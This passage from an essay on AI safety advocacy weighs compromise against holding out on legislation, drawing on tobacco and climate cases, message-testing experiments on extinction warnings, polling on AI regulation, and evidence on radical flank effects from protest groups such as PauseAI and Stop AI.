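The 2009 tobacco law is the best example here of a successful compromise, since Congress gave the FDA powers that campaigners had sought for years. Washington Monthly gives the earlier example of the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which Lyndon Johnson repeatedly weakened because he thought passing any bill would make the next one easier to pass. But the climate partnership compromised with companies, Bauman compromised with conservatives, and neither got a law. As with SB 1047, concessions didn't always win enough support from the people they were meant to please.

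Holding out has a similarly mixed record. Opponents of the 1997 tobacco settlement later won much of what it contained, without giving the industry immunity. European governments that refused to approve genetically modified crops got stricter labelling. But American health groups waited twelve years for the FDA to regulate tobacco, and refusing the Waxman–Markey climate bill didn't lead to a stronger national law.

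The cases differ in who benefited from a deadlock. When European governments disagreed, companies couldn't sell new genetically modified crops, so waiting didn't hurt campaigners. In the US, companies could keep emitting after the Senate failed to pass a climate bill. The failure of the McCain tobacco bill had mixed effects for the companies, because it left cigarettes without FDA regulation but also left the companies facing lawsuits, which led them to resume negotiations within months.

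A similar difference exists in AI policy. If Congress passes nothing, American companies can keep building more capable models, which suits people who oppose federal restrictions. But state AI laws also stay in force, so safety groups have less to lose by refusing a weak federal bill that would override those laws, at least while the states keep passing them.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

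Glantz and colleagues cite two earlier compromises that they think helped the tobacco industry. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs but stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising. The warnings also helped the companies defend themselves in court. When cigarette advertisements came off television and radio in 1970, broadcasters no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been more effective than the advertisements. Glantz and colleagues contrast these compromises with the ban on smoking on flights, which campaigners won despite fierce industry opposition.

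All three examples are relevant, but someone defending compromise could choose three others. Pertschuk's side can cite the civil rights law, for instance. Harrison also chose historical cases in which protest might have helped to restrain a technology, so his list can show that protest sometimes works but not how often.

Studying only successful campaigns, or only failed ones, can be misleading. Suppose opponents offer a compromise to 100 campaigns. Seventy accept and 30 refuse, and 20% of each group eventually achieve their main goal, so compromising made no difference. A historian who studied only the 20 successes would find that 14 of them, or 70%, had compromised, and might conclude that compromise works. But 56 of the 80 failures, also 70%, had compromised too, so someone who studied only those might conclude that compromise fails.

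Studying more campaigns wouldn't remove every problem, because campaigns don't receive offers at random. The tobacco companies, for example, negotiated in 1997 because they feared the lawsuits. A movement strong enough to frighten its opponents may do well whether or not it accepts their offer. Movements that never receive an offer are left out of the comparison. Deals that allies accepted without fighting each other are also easy to miss, because people write fewer leaflets and memoirs about them.

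How the opponents of the tobacco settlement are judged also depends on the date. In 1999 they could look as if they had wasted a great opportunity. By 2004 Givel and Glantz could list many later victories, but the Supreme Court's decision had made the lack of FDA regulation more serious.

A fairer study would choose its cases before anyone knew how they would end, and would include every serious offer in some field, such as all the state bills on frontier AI. Researchers would record how strong each campaign was, what its allies accepted or refused, and what would happen without a deal. They could then compare similar campaigns that made different choices, and check the results again after five and ten years.

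## How does the public respond to a general warning, a specific demand and a radical wing?

Researchers can show different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers, though they can't rerun the tobacco settlement or the nuclear freeze with different slogans. Most of these tests measure what people say a few minutes after reading a few paragraphs, which is very different from what a legislature does years later.

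### Asking for something specific

The best-known evidence that specific demands work comes from case studies rather than experiments. Daniel Cress and David Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. *The Role of Ideas* summarises their study as finding that clear diagnoses and remedies mattered most. Cress and Snow recorded whether each group won a say in official decisions, resources such as an office, legal rights, or relief such as more shelter beds. They then looked for combinations of six conditions that successful groups had in common. These conditions covered the groups' organisation, tactics, political surroundings, diagnoses and remedies.

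Cress and Snow also stressed that successful groups tended to be viable organisations that could meet regularly and keep going, which supports the suspicion that the clear groups succeeded partly because they were better run. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so a study of 15 groups leaves at least 49 combinations unobserved. Luck is also hard to rule out. If, to use invented figures, six of eight clear groups (75%) and two of seven vague ones (29%) succeeded, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the clear groups about one time in ten even if clarity made no difference.

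A small study can still be useful. Researchers who spend months with a group may see an official grant a particular request, and one group that succeeded despite being vague would disprove the claim that clarity is necessary. But the groups Cress and Snow studied were mostly trying to persuade city officials, who had the power to fix a shelter, so the results are better evidence about persuading officials than about persuading voters.

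American campaigns against data centres suggest that the public will also support a specific demand, at least when the decision is local. By early 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against such projects. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and the project was dropped. Residents can ask a local board to refuse a permit, and can see whether it does. They also worry about noise and electricity bills, so it is hard to tell how much of their support comes from the specific demand rather than the nearby harm.

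### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, AI's immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

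The table shows how the answers of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| Belief | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
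| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested a large number of hypotheses, and only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them clearly survive a correction for this. People who read about extinction became somewhat more worried about it and no less worried about other harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

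The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. But it didn't reappear in June. By a rough calculation from the published p-value, the June effect was between −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's. Everyone in the June sample was American, so a small distraction effect among Britons remains possible.

A reader can rate two dangers as serious, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, is mainly concerned about such choices. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that some people who worry about extinction multiply even a small probability of it by an enormous number of future lives. The result outweighs any present injustice, so money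 and political attention go to alignment.

As evidence, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and a fellow it placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that worried donors gained access, but not that anyone else lost it. Open Philanthropy gives heavily to global health, so without its AI programme the money might have gone to malaria prevention rather than to research on biased algorithms.

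*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Settling that question would require records of committee hearings and regulators' staff work from before and after extinction became a respectable topic. The federal bills of 2026 are slight evidence against distraction in institutions, since they would have protected state laws on child safety and overridden those on catastrophe.

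### Which warnings make people want to act?

A warning can do no harm and still fail to recruit anyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in an online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents answered 15 questions, each asking them to choose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

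Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six themes.

Because the method forces people to choose between messages, it can rank them but can't show how many people each would persuade. Even the top theme might persuade very few. There is also a reason to doubt that theme, because focus group participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

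Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index with environmental harms set at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the themes with one another and are not percentages of readers moved. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

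Extinction came last in both countries. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. Some of that difference comes from the choice of themes, because the American test didn't include an environmental message.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the message test wasn't designed to separate them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death but did better, which counts somewhat against the first reason. A campaigner worried about extinction could perhaps talk about an engineered pandemic instead, since the two subjects are closely related.

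People who hear a full argument may respond differently from people who read one sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

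An audience that starts at 50% isn't typical of the public. There was also no comparison group, and people asked straight after a persuasive evening may give the answer they think the organisers want. Noah Wilson's pilot study of 100 people had a similar weakness, because it asked them to report how their own views had changed, which people do badly. After about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules.

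These tests vary the danger but not the demand. To find out whether a specific demand helps, an experimenter could give half the readers of each warning a general call for action and the other half a specific one, such as mandatory outside testing. If 25% of people sign a petition after the general call and 28% after the specific one, detecting the difference reliably takes about 3,400 people in each group, roughly as many as in Social Change Lab's entire trial.

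### Has concern about losing control halved?

Some advocates of talking about everyday harms claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to a survey that the Seismic Foundation announced in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The survey covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

The claim is poorly supported. The fieldwork took place in June 2025, so unless respondents were asked to recall their earlier feelings, the higher figure must come from a different survey. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. Without two matching questions there is no trend to explain, and campaigners shouldn't repeat the figures until somebody produces those questions.

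A different cut-off can easily create a fall of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned in the summer of 2025, with 31% extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Counting only the first two groups would give 58%, and counting only the first would give 31%. Anthropic used a similarly generous cut-off in its own survey of Americans. It counted anyone who chose at least 2 on a five-point scale as worried, and found that 64% were worried about job losses.

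Poll results also depend on the exact wording of the question. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, reported by Futurism, found that 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. A person could expect such consequences from a social media algorithm without imagining that machines will take over.

Surveys that repeat a question are better for measuring change. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and found that worry about AI had grown since 2023, although most people still worried only a little. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, also finds that nervousness is growing. Neither source measured fear of losing control specifically, but their findings make it less likely that this fear has suddenly collapsed.

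### Support for particular policies

Large majorities of Americans and Britons say in polls that they want rules for AI. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for safety and data security even if they slowed development. In British polling, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found that 72% of Britons would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier, according to Transformer.

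Support is lower for stronger measures. In the poll the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept development after a good safety test. In the spring of 2023, about 51% of Americans supported a pause in AI research, about 25% opposed it, and many were neutral.

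Gallup's question included a drawback, slower development, but not one that most people would notice. Pollsters rarely ask whether voters would accept a smaller pension because AI shares had fallen, or a longer wait for a new medicine. Questions about making companies liable for harm have a similar weakness, since almost anyone can agree that a careless company should pay. It is harder to decide whether a company should pay when it followed the rules and a customer misused its model.

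Rival polls on SB 1047 show how much describing a bill's costs can change public support for it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that clear majorities of Californians supported the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, told respondents about a new regulatory agency, heavy fines and the risk that companies might leave the state. More of its respondents opposed the bill than supported it. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before being polled, so each group was largely measuring the effect of its own description.

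Competition with China might have a similar effect, but the experimental evidence is old. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave 2,000 Americans different short passages before asking about policy towards China. Neither a nationalist message nor one about AI's threat to humanity had a detectable effect on their preferences. Reading about the risks of an arms race made people slightly less keen on investing in military AI. But this was four years before ChatGPT, when respondents had little reason to think that a Chinese lead would affect them. The experiment is worth repeating with a question about a pause, and with some respondents told that China had agreed to stop too.

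### When radicals help moderates

A movement's radical flank consists of the groups whose tactics or aims go well beyond those of its mainstream. These groups can raise or lower support for the moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose in the 1960s as militant groups became more prominent. Donors may have given to the moderates because they found them less alarming.

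Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the tactics and aims of a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more. They saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

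If that result carries over to AI, a law-abiding group that demands a permanent ban won't make supporters of audits look more reasonable, however extreme its demand seems, but a group that blocks an office door might. That would undercut the hope that calls for a ban will shift public opinion towards weaker rules. However, the participants read about fictional situations that included a description of the moderate group, whereas news coverage may not mention the moderates at all.

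In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and caused long delays over several days. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues from Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that was not involved, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

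Three points is a small change, and the study had no similar country without a protest for comparison. The annual United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may have made people more favourable to environmental groups in general. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes the protest a more likely cause, but people who followed climate news closely that week would have heard about both events.

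Radicals can also make moderates look worse. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that carried them out, because observers identified less with the protesters. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s won over some white voters, while violence by protesters pushed some towards the Republicans.

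These findings are compatible because some people can tell a movement's groups apart and others can't. Suppose that people who can become 5 points more favourable to the moderates after a disruptive protest, and people who lump everyone together become 3 points less favourable. If k is the share who can tell the groups apart, the average change is

5k − 3(1 − k) = 8k − 3

The moderates gain only if k, the share of people who can tell the groups apart, is above three-eighths. They gain 1.8 points if the share is 60% and lose 1.4 if it is 20%. Friends of the Earth had been a household name in Britain for decades, whereas few people could name a moderate AI safety group. Violence probably increases the moderates' loss among people who blame the whole movement.

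Support for a group is also different from progress on its policy. The British campaign Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation, and most people disliked its methods. Transformer reports that the campaign said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab credits the campaign with greatly raising the profile of insulation and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. Energy prices also rose sharply soon afterwards, which would have made insulation a bigger issue even without the roadblocks.

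### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, founded in 2023, doesn't allow members to break the law at its events. Simpson and his colleagues' results give little reason to expect that PauseAI makes other groups look moderate, because its methods are ordinary, even though the international halt it wants would transform the industry. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

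Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and its members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 those offices went into lockdown over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. According to Transformer, the incident renewed doubts about whether activism was good for AI safety, and those doubts affected PauseAI too, although it wasn't involved.

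Other protesters have used lawful methods that are harder to ignore than a march. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest put no pressure on a company. The strikers asked companies, not governments, to change course, so a poll of voters would not measure much of the effect they hoped for.

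Nobody has good figures on public opinion before and after these protests. A national survey is unlikely to detect any change when only a few hundred people take part and most of the country never hears about it. A more practical survey would ask people who had seen coverage of a protest whether they could name a second AI safety group and say how its demands differed. If they couldn't, the protest would be unlikely to make a more moderate group look reasonable by comparison.

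### From a poll to a law

A person can agree with a policy without caring much about it. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and when it is low, politicians can usually ignore the majority. Trippenbach and colleagues note that respondents in the five-country survey of 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

AI may have become a more prominent public concern since the earlier survey. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show how fast concern rose. People who worry about AI over the next five years may also still vote on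 more immediate issues, such as food prices.

Suppose 800 of a district's 1,000 voters favour a new AI law and 100 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the law gains 8 votes and loses 20, despite 80% support. Backing the law gains more votes than it loses only if more than 2.5% of supporters would switch, so a campaign could change the politician's mind by making supporters care more about the issue, even if overall support stayed the same.

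Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on nearly 1,800 questions in American politics. In 2014 they reported that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for those of wealthy people and organised interests. Critics point out that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. The study also combined obscure questions with well-known ones, over which voters probably have more influence.

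California passed two AI laws in 2025. SB 243 followed news that teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, which alarmed parents. It requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for suicidal users and extra protections for children, but it does not regulate how companies train frontier models. SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from those models, drew much less public interest and became law after the largest companies' main objections had been met.
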